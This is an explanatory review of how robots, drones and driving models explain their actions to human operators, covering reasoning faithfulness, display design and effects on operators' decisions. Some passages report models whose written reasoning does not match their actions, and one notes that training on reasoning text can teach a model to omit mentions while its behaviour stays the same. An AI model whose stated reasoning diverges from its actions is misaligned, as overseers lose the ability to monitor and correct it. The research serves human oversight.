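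People's questions also depended on how they learned about the robot's work. Details of what it did accounted for 36% of questions about the written reports but 16% of questions about the videos, which already showed many of those details. A refinery operator who sees only a dot on a map may be more like the people who read the reports. However, the participants were members of the public thinking about household robots, and none of them was responsible for stopping one.

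The questions that people rated most important are also the hardest to answer from a log. One participant asked what happens if the robot drops a piece of clothing. A log records only past events, so if the robot hasn't dropped anything, a language model with only the log would have to guess. To answer a question such as "What would you do if the gusts got stronger?" at the refinery, software could instead run the planner with stronger gusts and have the language model put the result into words.

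### A robot arm that writes before it moves

*Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (Trinh, Azam and colleagues, 2026) describes DeepThinkVLA, a vision-language-action model with 2.9 billion parameters that controls a robot arm. The model receives a camera image and an instruction, such as "turn on the stove". It first writes a short passage, which here gives the stove's position in the image, notes that the arm is close to it, and ends with an instruction to turn the knob. It then uses the image, the original instruction and this passage to produce the next ten small movements at once. After those movements, it takes a new image and writes a new passage.

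An operator could read the passage before the arm moves and, if the interface allowed it, correct a mistake. Researchers have promoted such models partly for that reason. Correcting the text only helps if it changes what the arm does.

### Changing the reasoning to see if the action changes

Trinh and colleagues tested this in simulation by swapping object names in the instruction, the written reasoning or both. For example, "turn on the stove" might become "turn on the cream cheese box". All ten tasks took place in the same scene, so the picture alone could not show which task the robot should do. Each row of the table covers 600 attempts.

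| Instruction | Written reasoning | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The model's own | 97.3% |
| Correct | Object names swapped | 76.5% |
| Object names swapped | The model's own, based on the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
| Object names swapped | Replaced with reasoning based on the correct instruction | 59.3% |

The clearest result comes from comparing the last two rows. The instruction was equally wrong in both, but correct reasoning raised the success rate by 47.8 percentage points, with gains on every task. So the text affects the arm's movements. Other things affect them too, because success was still 38 points below the normal rate. The researchers had predicted a shortfall of only 5 to 15 points.

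In the second row, the robot still did the right task about three times in four, even with the wrong objects in its reasoning. An operator who read "cream cheese box" in those runs would have expected the wrong movement. The robot may have succeeded partly because many of the swapped-in objects weren't in the scene, so the arm couldn't have gone to them. The researchers watched recordings of five attempts. Two failed, and in both the arm went for the object named in the altered text.

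The text also had less influence when the scene made the task clearer. On three other sets of tasks, swapping the names in the reasoning lowered performance by only 3 to 6 points. A refinery drone with a boom filling its camera image might likewise turn regardless of its text. Other models may depend on their text far more. Trinh and colleagues cite a test of GraspVLA in which the reasoning and the instruction described different tasks. The robot completed the task described in the reasoning in 94% of trials and never completed the one in the instruction.

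The influence of written reasoning on decisions can vary even within one family of models. In *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested driving models from the carmaker Li Auto on choosing a direction command and on drawing a path to a target as a series of points. When the researchers replaced the written reasoning with an unrelated passage and left the image unchanged, the score for direction commands fell from 72.1% to 11.8%. Reversing only the direction words in the model's own reasoning lowered it to 16.8%. But the average error of the path rose only from 1.83 to 2.00 metres with the unrelated passage, and to 1.88 metres with the reversed directions.

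They also measured how much the reasoning contributed to a correct decision *d*, given the image *v*, the prompt *p* and the reasoning *r*:

*c* = log *P*(*d* | *v*, *p*, *r*) − log *P*(*d* | *v*, *p*, blank text)

The average was 1.81 for direction commands and 0.09 for paths. If these are natural logarithms, the reasoning made the correct command about six times as likely, but the correct path only about 9% more likely. A passenger who read "turn left" would have learned a lot about the command but very little about the exact path.

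Written reasoning doesn't always improve driving. A version of the strongest Li Auto model that wrote no reasoning scored 73.5% on direction commands, compared with 72.1% with reasoning. The best score, 74.5%, came from a version that chose the command first and wrote the explanation afterwards. On a simulated robot arm, the same order gave 69.2% success, compared with 67.1% for reasoning first and 62.0% for no reasoning. Lin and colleagues conclude that reasoning is most useful as training material. Their design improves performance but makes the explanations less faithful. The operator would get an explanation from the same network that chose the command, but text written after the command can't have caused it.

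### Reasoning that doesn't match the movement

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, distinguish faithful reasoning from "functional" reasoning, which only has to improve the robot's performance. They edited hazards such as fires and falling cyclists into 66 images of real driving scenes to test whether driving models responded. Alpamayo 1.5, an open model from NVIDIA, mentioned the hazard appropriately in 16.9% of cases and changed its path appropriately in 15.4%. It did both, with the reasoning matching the path, in only 4.6%. In one scene with a cyclist, it wrote that it would yield but steered without slowing down.

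These rates show that a model can write a sensible sentence about a hazard and still plan a path that doesn't account for it. They don't measure how the models perform on ordinary roads, because none had trained on AI-generated images.

The researchers then trained their own driving model to be more consistent. A second model, called Pinocchio, checked five links, including whether the description matched the scene and whether the path matched the stated reason. On about 20,000 scenes from Germany, all five links held in 61.4% of cases, compared with 43.4% for a version trained only to predict accurate paths. The more consistent model's paths were slightly less accurate. Its reasoning and path both responded to the edited hazards in 7.6% of cases, but there were so few of these scenes that the gain over Alpamayo amounts to about two images.

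Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that consistency is necessary for faithfulness but doesn't prove it. A network could write "slowing for the cyclist" and slow down because of a shadow on the road. Distinguishing a faithful explanation from a merely consistent one requires an intervention, such as removing the cyclist from the image or changing the text.

### Training can hide the evidence

Rewarding or penalising a model's written reasoning may change what the model writes without changing what it does. Suppose a robot company penalised a drone's model whenever its reasoning mentioned flying close to pipework. The model might learn to keep the drone away from pipework, or it might just learn not to mention the pipework. Someone who monitored only the text couldn't tell which had happened.

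Pinocchio's reward is less vulnerable to this problem because it also compares the text with the path. But a company that trains on written reasoning should still measure the drone's actual clearance separately, with a sensor or simulator that the text can't affect.

### "Avoiding crane"

When the refinery operator reads "avoiding crane", the words may be a record, an inference or an invention. They are a record if the planner logged that a reported crane boom had closed the direct leg and the language model worded that entry. They are an inference if the log contains only the turn and the model connected it with a crane job on the day's work schedule. The inference could be right, but the drone may have turned because of gusts. The words are an invention if no crane appears in the data and the model named something drones often avoid.

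A record can still be wrong about the site, because the detector may have mistaken steam for a boom. If the drone runs on a vision-language-action model, the words it produced before the turn may have helped cause it, but the order alone doesn't prove that they did.

An interface can help the operator tell these cases apart by attaching the evidence to the sentence:

- the log entry behind it, with a time before the turn
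- the sensor that reported the object, and whether a second sensor confirmed it
- the camera frame in which the detector found the object
- the route the planner chooses when software deletes the object and runs it again.

Ordinary software should attach these items, because a language model could invent a log entry as easily as it could invent a crane. The same software can block any sentence that names an object missing from the log. This check would have caught the non-existent variables in the memory-exercise test, but it would not catch a real variable that had nothing to do with the decision. If a model reasons in text, software can also compare that text with the planned movement before the machine carries it out, and flag "yielding" when the plan doesn't include slowing down.

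Speed matters here too. The language model that read all of the household robot's logs took 7.9 seconds on average, and the refinery drone would fly 79 metres in that time. A template could show the planner's entry almost at once, and a language model could answer follow-up questions later. With the evidence attached, the message might read: "Direct leg closed: boom reported by front camera at 14:03:07, not confirmed by laser scanner. Without the boom: direct leg." If the log contains no reason for the turn, the message should be "Left planned route, cause not recorded", so that the operator would know to check the camera instead of looking for a crane.

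## What to show the operator, and when

The refinery operator must notice and understand an explanation before using it, with a map and several video feeds on the same screen. Designers choose how much the explanation contains, whether it is given as text, a picture or speech, when it is given, and whether that happens automatically or only when the operator asks. A faithful explanation can still fail if a busy operator misses it, misreads it or believes it too easily.

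### Three levels of transparency

*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), from the US Army Research Laboratory, is one guide to what to show. It sorts the information a display can give an operator into three levels, modelled on Endsley's three levels of situation awareness.

| Level | What the display gives | At the refinery |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Current state, goal and proposed action | "Leaving direct leg for a 700-metre detour to the next inspection point" |
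| 2 | The reasoning and constraints behind the action | "Front camera reports a boom across the direct leg" |
| 3 | The predicted outcome and how uncertain it is | "Arrival 30 seconds late. Laser scanner has not confirmed the boom" |

Each of Endsley's levels of what a person knows builds on the one below, but a designer can leave out one of Chen's levels because they describe what the display supplies. Chen and colleagues suggest that showing the proposed action and the predicted outcome may be enough when time is short.

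That advice doesn't suit the refinery detour very well. The planner predicts a 30-second delay whether the boom is real or just steam, because it works from the same map. The operator would know to look for a boom in the camera image only if shown the reason. Levels 1 and 3 would be enough for a different decision, such as whether the battery has enough charge for the extra 30 seconds.

Chen and colleagues do not expect transparency to raise trust automatically. If a display shows that a machine is unreliable, the operator should trust the machine less. Higher trust after an explanation therefore doesn't show that the explanation was good, since people may also have trusted the machine more when it was wrong.

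The evidence on displaying uncertainty is mixed. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), an update of the model, reviews experiments on several simulated systems, including a robotic mule that carries supplies for soldiers. People understood the mule's reasoning and predicted its future state better when the display added projected outcomes, but they did not improve further when it also showed how uncertain the mule's information was. In a planning task with several unmanned vehicles, people performed best when the display showed uncertainty, but they also took longer to respond, and an operator with 20 seconds may not have that extra time.

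### Redesigning a search display

Agrawal and Cleland-Huang studied these choices using DroneResponse, the system in which several drones search for a missing person. Their first display put each event next to the drone's icon on the map. A separate box showed the drone's action, the reason for it, and operational details such as changes in speed, altitude and flight mode.

They showed recordings of simulated missions to 26 students from a course on drone software. When several events happened at once, 83% of the students could not understand or check them all. The researchers then made four changes:

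- They put the camera frames behind a detection into the explanation box, so that people could check the report without searching the screen.
- They paired each event with the resulting action in a short label beside the drone, such as mist detected and flying lower and slower.
- They opened the detailed box only when the drone's confidence in its decision was below a set level. Otherwise, the drone's information panel just gained a coloured border.
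- They made a controller icon and a request for manual control blink when a drone needed a person to take over.

### Five videos

The researchers tested the new display with five videos of recorded missions, each about 90 seconds long. Seventy-eight crowd workers with no experience of operating drones each watched one video. Seven people with drone experience, including pilots, developers and researchers, watched all five. The researchers froze each video after a drone explained its behaviour, then asked viewers what was going on.

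| Video | What the drones reported | Was it true? | Crowd workers' median workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | A person | No | 66 |
| V2 | Mist | Yes | 72.5 |
| V3 | Mist and a person, explained briefly | Only the person | 86 |
| V4 | Mist and a person, explained in detail | Only the person | 84.5 |
| V5 | A mechanical failure and a new route | Yes, both | 74 |

With brief explanations, 64% of the crowd workers were aware of both events and understood how the drones responded, compared with 48% with detailed explanations. Only a quarter of the V4 viewers noticed that a drone had switched from searching to tracking a person. Six of the seven experts were aware of both actions in V3, although they didn't know the operational details. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang conclude that such details distracted people and that an explanation should contain only what the operator needs for an immediate decision.

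The conclusion is reasonable, but the evidence for it is weak. Each video had about 16 crowd workers on average, so a gap of 16 percentage points is a difference of two or three people and could easily be due to chance.

The workload scores come from a standard questionnaire about mental demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and performance. They give no evidence that brief explanations reduce workload, because V3 scored slightly higher than V4. V5 also had two events but scored much lower. The researchers point out that its viewers didn't have to switch between the map and the video panel to find out what was happening. Checking the reports may have been harder work than reading them. When only one drone reported an event, more than 80% of crowd workers looked at its video or mentioned wanting to. When two drones reported events, in V3 and V4, only about 20% looked at both videos.

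### Whether the explanations caused automation bias

Five of the seven experts accepted the drone's false detection of a person in video V1. The crowd workers perceived 23% of the mission's status correctly in that video, compared with 62.5% in V2, where the drone was right. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang conclude that explanations made automation bias worse.

Their experiment can't show this, because every video contained an explanation. It compares drones that were right with drones that were wrong. People might have accepted the false person just as readily without an explanation. To test the claim, the researchers would have needed another group to watch the same drone follow the same object with no explanation.

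The picture may also have been part of the problem. Of the 15 crowd workers' comments about difficulty recognising objects in the video, 10 concerned V1. A viewer who can't make out the object has little contrary evidence to ignore, so accepting the report isn't clearly automation bias. In a search for a drowning person, it may be right to treat a doubtful shape as a person until somebody has checked. Still, most of the experts believed a person was there, which would be a serious mistake if it drew a rescue boat away from the real victim.

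### When the drone is confidently wrong

Opening the detailed box only when confidence is low saves space for the reports that seem most doubtful, but it fails when a detector is confident and wrong. The false mist report in V3 had high confidence, so viewers saw only the brief version. Two of the seven experts spotted the error.

Suppose the refinery display shows the camera frame only when the detector's confidence is below 80%. If the detector mistakes a plume of steam for a crane boom with 60% confidence, the operator sees the frame and can recognise the steam. At 93% confidence, the operator sees only "Boom detected: taking detour". The operator needs the frame just as much in the second case, but the display withholds it because of a confidence score from the same detector that made the mistake.

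Other triggers depend less on the detector's confidence. The display could open the frame whenever the camera and the laser scanner give conflicting readings, or whenever a wrong decision would have serious consequences. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang recommend considering the harm an unwarranted action could do, as well as confidence. They also expect that helping people check a decision works better than showing a confidence score, though they did not test this. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) recommends showing the data and the method as well as the system's confidence. For a single drone, the simplest solution is to keep a small camera frame on the screen for every detour.

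### How much is too much

Agrawal and Cleland-Huang propose a limit of four pieces of information per explanation, because people who watched a short video correctly reported four details on average. That average partly reflects how much they could remember. An operator can look again at a message that stays on the screen, so the limit matters most for messages that disappear.

Filtering is another way to reduce how much the operator sees. In *Human-agent Explainability*, Mualla, Tchappi and colleagues (2020) tested it as part of a design called HAEXA, using a simulation of package-delivery drones. Each drone gave its messages a priority, and a program called the Operator Assistant Agent passed on only those above a threshold. The messages were typically about which drone should carry a package or about a damaged package.

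Twenty-seven students watched the same simulation. Eleven saw no explanations, eight saw all of them and eight saw a filtered set. On a five-point scale, the students who saw explanations rated their understanding at a median of 4, compared with 3 for those who saw none. Those who saw explanations were also asked whether the one for the last sequence, which had 10 drones and 16 packages, had too many details. The median rating was 3.5 in the group that saw every explanation and 2.5 in the filtered group.

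However, the filtered group did not feel better informed. When asked whether watching the simulation once was enough to understand it, they gave a median rating of 3, while the group that received every message gave 4. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance. More messages may have made people feel both overloaded and well informed. The study doesn't show which group understood more, because Mualla and colleagues asked students to rate their own understanding instead of testing it.

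HAEXA's filter has a weakness similar to the confidence rule's. The drones set their own priorities, so a drone that misjudges an event's importance can keep it off the operator's screen. The threshold also stays the same throughout a run, whether one drone has a problem or ten do.

An extra detail can do harm if people don't know how to interpret it. In two experiments described in the 2018 update of the transparency model, people guided a convoy with help from RoboLeader, software that recommended route changes. Some participants saw only the recommendation, some also saw a reason such as "Dense fog ahead", and some saw the reason with the age of the information, as in "Dense fog ahead, 1 hour".

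In the first experiment, participants had information about their original route but not the new one. The reason alone improved their choices and made them less likely to accept recommendations uncritically. When they were also told how old that information was, they did about as badly as people who got no reason. The update's explanation is that the time was ambiguous, since a person might wonder whether fog from an hour ago has cleared or thickened. In the second experiment, participants also had information about the new route. The reason then helped little and seemed to worsen the choices of people who had described themselves as prone to complacency.

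The right amount therefore depends on what is already on the screen. *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (2026) reports similar reactions from ship's officers who supervised a collision-avoidance system. They liked explanations that compared its manoeuvre with an alternative, but their answers also suggested a higher workload. One officer paid little attention to the explanations in the first scenario because the path drawn on the screen was clear enough. Another thought they could be useful when several ships were involved. At the refinery, a line drawn around a crane that the operator can see may need no words, but a line that bends around an apparently empty space does need some.

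Users tend to prefer explanations that balance detail and clarity, but their ratings give designers little guidance. *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (2026) compared three designs for explaining how a robot avoids objects. People found the balanced design more useful and satisfying than one of the other two. Its apparent advantages in dependability and appropriate information were not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

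### Pictures, numbers and speech

Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2026), in *What Is My Robot Thinking?*, compared pictures with speech while keeping the robot's software the same. Twenty-five people used a joystick to move a robot arm, while the software guessed which object they wanted and helped them reach it. The arm's movement was a blend of the two:

*u* = (1 − α) *u*ₕ + α *u*ᵣ

Here *u*ₕ is the person's command, *u*ᵣ is the software's, and α is a number from 0 to 1 that rises with the software's confidence in its guess. If α is 0.7 and the guess is wrong, the software's command for the wrong object has more than twice the weight of the person's. Without a display, the person has to work out from the arm's movement which object the software has guessed.

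Each participant tried four kinds of feedback. In two, they saw either a box around the object the software had chosen or boxes around every candidate with confidence scores. In the other two, they heard either the name of the chosen object or a list of likely candidates with percentages. They also tried assistance with no feedback and a joystick with no assistance.

With all four kinds of feedback, the software's guess matched the person's goal more of the time and changed less often than it did with assistance that gave no feedback. The four kinds did not differ significantly from each other. Belsare and colleagues treat fewer changes in the guess as fewer corrections by the person, although they did not count joystick corrections directly. Naming the goal was enough to get the benefit, and showing the full list of possibilities didn't measurably add to it.

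People's preferences did depend on the task:

| Preferred interface | Placing groceries on shelves | Sorting cluttered recycling |
|---|---|---|
| Box around the chosen object | 24% | 48% |
| Boxes and scores for every candidate | 52% | 16% |
| Spoken name of the chosen object | 12% | 16% |
| Spoken list with percentages | 0% | 8% |
| No feedback, with or without assistance | 12% | 12% |

People liked seeing the scores when there was little else to look at. In the cluttered scene, one participant didn't look at the labels or numbers. People disliked spoken lists because they had to listen while steering, whereas they could glance at a picture whenever they wanted. A few preferred a brief spoken name because it let them keep their eyes on the arm.

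These participants steered the arm all the time, while the refinery operator intervenes only occasionally. A short sound might suit that operator better than it suited them, because someone watching another drone may not notice a new line on the map. The sound could signal the detour, and the screen could show the details.

Graphics can also show the reason for a decision. Chen and colleagues describe a proposed map display that gives larger icons to vehicles that can reach a target sooner and fainter icons to vehicles poorly suited to the task. An operator can see at a glance why the software did not choose the nearest vehicle. Chen and colleagues are more doubtful about an icon that uses colours and panels to show five kinds of information on trust and risk, because people would have to memorise too many combinations.

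Numerical probabilities are easy to misread. A rise from 95% to 99% looks small, but the odds go from 19:1 to 99:1. Chen and colleagues recommend considering ranges or graphics instead, and advise that military displays give the chance of success, because people take more risks when they think in terms of losses. At the refinery, this would mean showing a 90% chance of a safe flight on the direct leg and 99.8% on the detour. The equivalent collision risks are 10% and 0.2%, which make the fiftyfold difference much easier to see, so they may be better to display when the operator is choosing between two routes.

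### Volunteering an explanation

DroneResponse shows its explanations without being asked, because its operators have little time. Software that only answers questions depends on the operator suspecting something is wrong. The crew of Watchkeeper WK006, for example, had no obvious reason to ask whether the drone had registered a landing.

Showing the operator everything unprompted would recreate the overload that the DroneResponse students experienced. A workable compromise is to show one line whenever the machine leaves its plan, changes its goal or needs help, and to provide the rest on request. At the refinery, that line would name the detour and the boom, and would appear beside a small camera frame.

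Offering the extra information through a chatbot can make operators more easily misled when the software is wrong. In *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026) gave people similar evidence about drone security alerts through either a dashboard or a chatbot. People rated the chatbot slightly higher for usefulness, but they were less likely to stick to a correct judgement when the software was wrong. Fluent answers may make people less inclined to look at the evidence, so a chat window should show the camera frame along with its reply.

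### Before the turn or after it

If operators see an explanation before the drone turns, they know what it is about to do and have a chance to stop it. After the turn, an explanation can only help them decide whether to reverse it, or help them prepare for the next flight.

Suppose the refinery planner chooses the detour five seconds before the drone has to turn. The display could immediately draw the new route as a dashed line, with the words "Turning in 5 seconds: boom reported ahead". The operator would have 25 seconds to decide instead of 20. Chen and colleagues describe a control interface, FLEX-IT, that draws possible routes as dashed lines and makes them solid once the operator confirms the plan. A drone with a human on the loop doesn't wait for that confirmation, so its line would become solid when the drone turned.

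An announcement also lets the operator check the drone's movements against its plan. If the drone leaves the dashed line, the operator knows immediately that it is no longer following the announced plan. The operator can't check a justification given after the turn in this way, because the software can produce a reason that fits whichever way the drone went.

Studies of cars support early explanations, at least judging by people's impressions. *Look Who's Talking Now* (Du, Haspiel and colleagues, 2019) found that drivers trusted an automated vehicle more, and preferred it, when it explained itself before acting, though their anxiety and workload didn't differ. *Explainable robotic systems* (2020) describes another driving study that gave explanations seven seconds before an action, one second before it or seven seconds after it. Earlier explanations led to better understanding.

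In *Reactive or Proactive?*, LeMasurier, Gautam and colleagues (2024) tested early warnings of failure with a robot that had to fetch a screw for a gearbox kit. The 186 online participants watched videos in which an experimenter caused problems, such as moving the screw bin while the robot was reaching for it. One version of the robot explained a failed step afterwards, for example by saying that it couldn't pick up the screw because it couldn't detect one. Another continuously checked the conditions the task depended on. When one no longer held, it named the problem and said which step it would be unable to do. Participants rated the early explanations as more timely and easier to understand, and the robot that gave them as more intelligent and trustworthy.

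But the early messages also contained better information. A worker who reads "Could not detect the screw" can't tell whether to refill the bin or move it back, whereas the check that failed can identify the problem. The two systems LeMasurier and colleagues compared therefore differed in both timing and detail, and their results can't separate the effect of an earlier message from that of a more specific cause. This hardly matters to a factory choosing between the two systems, because the checks provide both.

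Early announcements have drawbacks too. If the planner switches routes often, the dashed line will keep changing, and the operator might learn to ignore it. The software could wait until a new route has stayed the best one for a second or so, though the warning would then come slightly later. European machinery law will require some machines to communicate their planned actions, but a drone can't announce every movement in advance. If a runtime monitor makes the drone swerve to avoid the pipework, the explanation has to come afterwards. It should include whether the drone will now return to its route, because that is what the operator has to decide about next.

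## Whether explanations improve operators' decisions

An explanation improves an operator's decisions if it leads the operator to accept more of the machine's right choices or reject more of its wrong ones. Many user studies instead measure things that are easier to assess, such as whether people were satisfied, trusted the machine or felt informed. Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates*, showed people up to four kinds of information about how often a household robot succeeded and how it tended to fail. With each extra kind, people agreed more strongly that they had enough information to judge the robot. But someone who feels well informed can still give the robot a task it will fail. Higher trust doesn't show that decisions have improved either, since people may also trust the machine when it is wrong.

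### Accuracy can rise while operators catch fewer errors

To measure appropriate reliance, researchers have to count operators' responses to the machine's right and wrong decisions separately. In a hypothetical case, a machine makes 100 decisions, 80 of them right. An operator loses 10 points for accepting a wrong decision and 1 point for rejecting a right one.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
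|---|---|---|
| Right decisions accepted, out of 80 | 70 | 78 |
| Wrong decisions accepted, out of 20 | 10 | 16 |
| Errors caught | 10 | 4 |
| Operators' correct choices, out of 100 | 80 | 82 |
| Total cost | 10 × 10 + 10 × 1 = 110 | 16 × 10 + 2 × 1 = 162 |

With explanations, operators make the correct choice slightly more often, because most of the machine's decisions are right and operators now accept nearly all of them. But they catch only 4 errors instead of 10, and the total cost rises by almost half, so measuring only accuracy would make a worse result look like an improvement.

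The explanations lead operators to accept six more wrong decisions and reject eight fewer right ones. They therefore do more harm than good if accepting a wrong decision is more than 8/6 (about 1.3) times as bad as rejecting a right one.

The penalties are reversed in the earlier refinery example, where allowing a needless detour loses 50 points and overriding a justified one loses 100. With the same counts, explanations would reduce the average loss from 15 points per detour to 10, the same as accepting every detour without looking. The explanations would prevent some bad overrides but make the operator worse at spotting steam.

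Researchers often separate these two effects with measures from signal detection theory, which deals with how well people tell a signal from noise. Let *H* be the share of right advice that people accept and *F* the share of wrong advice that they accept. The function *z* converts each share into a position on a normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Then

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

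*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

Sensitivity, *d*′, is higher when people are better at telling right advice from wrong. Response bias, *c*, is more negative when they are more willing to agree. In the invented case, *H* rises from 0.875 to 0.975 and *F* from 0.5 to 0.8. Sensitivity barely changes, from 1.15 to 1.12, while bias goes from −0.58 to −1.40, so the explanations made people more willing to agree but no better at telling right advice from wrong.

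### Choosing a vehicle for a mission

The DroneResponse videos all contained explanations, so they couldn't show whether explanations made people accept a false report. In experiments on managing several uncrewed vehicles, software recommends a plan, and a person accepts it or picks the alternative. Researchers vary how much of the software's reasoning appears on the screen, so they can compare decisions made with more and less explanation. They call the amount shown "transparency", and many base their displays on the three levels proposed by Chen and colleagues.

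In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) had each participant complete eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. The software suggested a first and second choice of plan for each mission. The software was wrong in three of the eight missions because of outside information, such as the commander's intent. As transparency increased, participants performed better and trusted the software more, and their workload and response times did not increase.

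In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2021), participants could check the software's advice with a calculator but lost money each time they did. Greater transparency didn't make decisions more accurate or change workload, but participants used the calculator less. Loft and colleagues count this as a benefit because participants also saved time. That is fair if speed matters and accuracy holds up, but participants were making less use of a check that didn't depend on the software.

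Two later papers used a similar task and reported separately how often people accepted right and wrong advice. On each mission, a person saw a map with two vehicles and scores for their travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect them. Symbols on the map showed conditions, such as rain, that would raise or lower a score. A program called the Recommender suggested which vehicle to use. The low-transparency display showed only how much weight the program gave each score. The high-transparency display also showed which vehicle the program rated better on each score, with a bar chart of every condition it had factored in.

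People could find the Recommender's mistakes by comparing the chart with the map, although they had at most 30 seconds to do it. If the Recommender had left out the rain, the rain symbol appeared on the map but not on the chart. If it had miscalculated the effect of the rain, the chart showed the wrong number.

The two papers are *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) and *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (2025), which reports two experiments by Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues. All the participants were students. The last three columns of the table give the effect of high transparency compared with low.

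| Experiment | People | Advice that was right | Acceptance of right advice | Rejection of wrong advice | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* | 131 | 75% | Higher | No significant change | Slightly lower |
| Tatasciore and colleagues, first experiment | 73 | 80% | Rose from 88% to 92% | No significant change | Not measured separately |
| Tatasciore and colleagues, second experiment | 88 | 80% | Higher | No significant change | No significant change |

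In all three experiments, people accepted more of the right advice but did not reject significantly more of the wrong advice, even though the evidence against it was on the screen. Tatasciore and colleagues then pooled these results with those of earlier experiments on the same task. Across all six experiments, high transparency improved sensitivity, sped up correct decisions, reduced workload and raised trust. It also made people more inclined to agree with the Recommender, but didn't help them reject wrong advice.

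Part of that inclination to agree comes from the formula for *c*. If people accept more right advice and the same amount of wrong advice, *c* becomes more negative even though they have made no new mistakes. In the first experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues, the rise in acceptance of right advice from 88% to 92% would by itself account for roughly 0.12 of the measured 0.18 shift in *c*. The experiments therefore give good evidence that transparency failed to help people catch errors, but much weaker evidence that it made them miss more.

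These participants also had an easier job than the refinery operator, because they had no other machine to watch and nothing happened until they chose a plan. The refinery drone acts without waiting for the operator, so taking time to think has the same effect as accepting the detour.

### Reviews of transparency research

Reviews of a wider range of tasks are mostly favourable. *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Sargent et al., 2023) is a meta-analysis of many transparency experiments. More transparency had a large positive effect on the accuracy of people and automation working together, and a medium effect on speed. It also improved situation awareness and made people depend on the automation more, which raises accuracy when the automation is right more often than the person would be alone.

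Explanations sometimes help people reject bad advice. The systematic review *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* includes a study in which greater transparency increased both correct acceptances and correct rejections. It also reports some evidence that transparency helped people start evasive manoeuvres sooner when a drone met a hazard. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* lists as exceptions some experiments that found no benefit and others in which people became less accurate because they agreed with the advice too readily.

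### COGLE and explanations after the decision

A US defence research project called COGLE, short for "common ground learning and explanation", tested whether people could learn from explanations how to make a decision themselves. *Explaining autonomous drones* (Stefik, Youngblood and Pirolli, 2021) describes a simulation in which drones carry supplies to field units in the mountains. Two AI pilots each planned a flight for the same mission, and a person had to choose the better drone. Both pilots had weaknesses, so the better choice depended on the terrain and the mission's goals.

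COGLE gave three kinds of explanation:

- "What" explanations compared in words what each drone did on the mission.
- "Why" explanations described what each pilot was good at. The software worked this out from experiments with counterfactuals, in which it altered the conditions.
- "Where" explanations marked risks on the map that the person might have overlooked, such as obstacles near the flight path.

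The user study tested whether seeing explanations after a decision taught people to pick the better drone on their own. The explanations had only a small effect, and participants did not learn to weigh the many factors in a complex mission as well as the AI pilots did.

Stefik and colleagues concluded that explanations for this kind of task would help more before the decision. An explanation given afterwards has to teach a general lesson, which the person must remember and apply to a mission with different mountains and risks, while one given beforehand only has to point out what matters on the current mission. A refinery operator might learn over several flights that the detector confuses steam with cranes, but would find it easier to look at a camera frame as the drone turns. COGLE's user study didn't test explanations given before the decision, so their advantage is still a hypothesis.

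The National Academies expect explanations to help operators mostly on the next occasion. If people learn little from explanations of past decisions, as this result suggests, that benefit may be small too, at least where many factors interact.

### The explanation people prefer and the one they learn from

The format of an explanation can affect how much people learn from it, and the format they rate highest may not be the one that teaches them most. Tambwekar and Gombolay (2024), in *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*, tested this with 231 online participants and a simulated self-driving car on a three-lane highway. The car followed a small decision tree, and each participant saw the tree's rules in one of four formats: the tree itself, a paragraph of text, a simplified and indented text, or a short program. All four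 were faithful because they contained the rules that controlled the car.

Participants first watched four clips of about eight seconds and chose what the car would do next from five options. They then did the task again with the explanation. The researchers weighted each answer by the participant's confidence:

score = Σ *c*ₐ δₐ − Σ *c*ᵦ δᵦ

Here δ is +1 for a correct prediction and −1 for a wrong one, and *c* is the person's confidence, from 0.2 to 1. The first sum covers the four predictions made with the explanation, and the second covers the four made without it. A person who becomes more confident in a wrong answer loses points, so this is a better measure for safety than a count of correct answers.

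People who saw the tree correctly predicted an estimated 1.1 to 1.3 more of the four clips than people who saw either text. They also scored about 2.5 points higher than people who saw the simplified text. But people rated the simplified text as more useful than the tree, so a company that chose its display from a satisfaction survey would have picked the format people learned less from.

Participants' first impressions of the car also affected how they rated the explanations. Before the task, each participant saw a one-minute video in which the car either reached a finish line or crashed, although the same rules controlled it in both videos. An operator who has just seen a drone crash may judge its next explanation partly by that crash.

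A tree this small has at most eight outcomes, so a person can follow it from top to bottom, but the rules of a real drone would fill many screens. The participants also only had to predict the car's movements and never had to stop it.

In *From "No Clear Winner" to an Effective XAI Process*, Dodge, Anderson and colleagues found it harder to improve people's predictions in a strategy game with a less readable AI. They had 124 people watch the AI make 14 decisions. Some saw saliency maps, some saw predicted rewards broken down by type, some saw both and some neither. When participants later described how they thought the AI worked, only those who had seen both types of explanation did significantly better than those who had seen none. In every group, success at predicting the AI's next move varied widely between decisions, and participants didn't seem to improve with practice.

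### Why the results differ

Transparency experiments tend to show clear benefits, while the benefits in the COGLE and strategy game studies were small or inconsistent. One reason is that the studies measured different abilities. In the transparency experiments with vehicles, people judged a plan with the reasoning in front of them. The COGLE and strategy game studies tested what people had learned from explanations of earlier decisions.

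Whether a person can check the reason also matters. In the vehicle task, the map and the Recommender's chart were on the same screen, so people could compare them. A saliency map shows which parts of the input a network was sensitive to, but a player has no independent record of which parts should have mattered.

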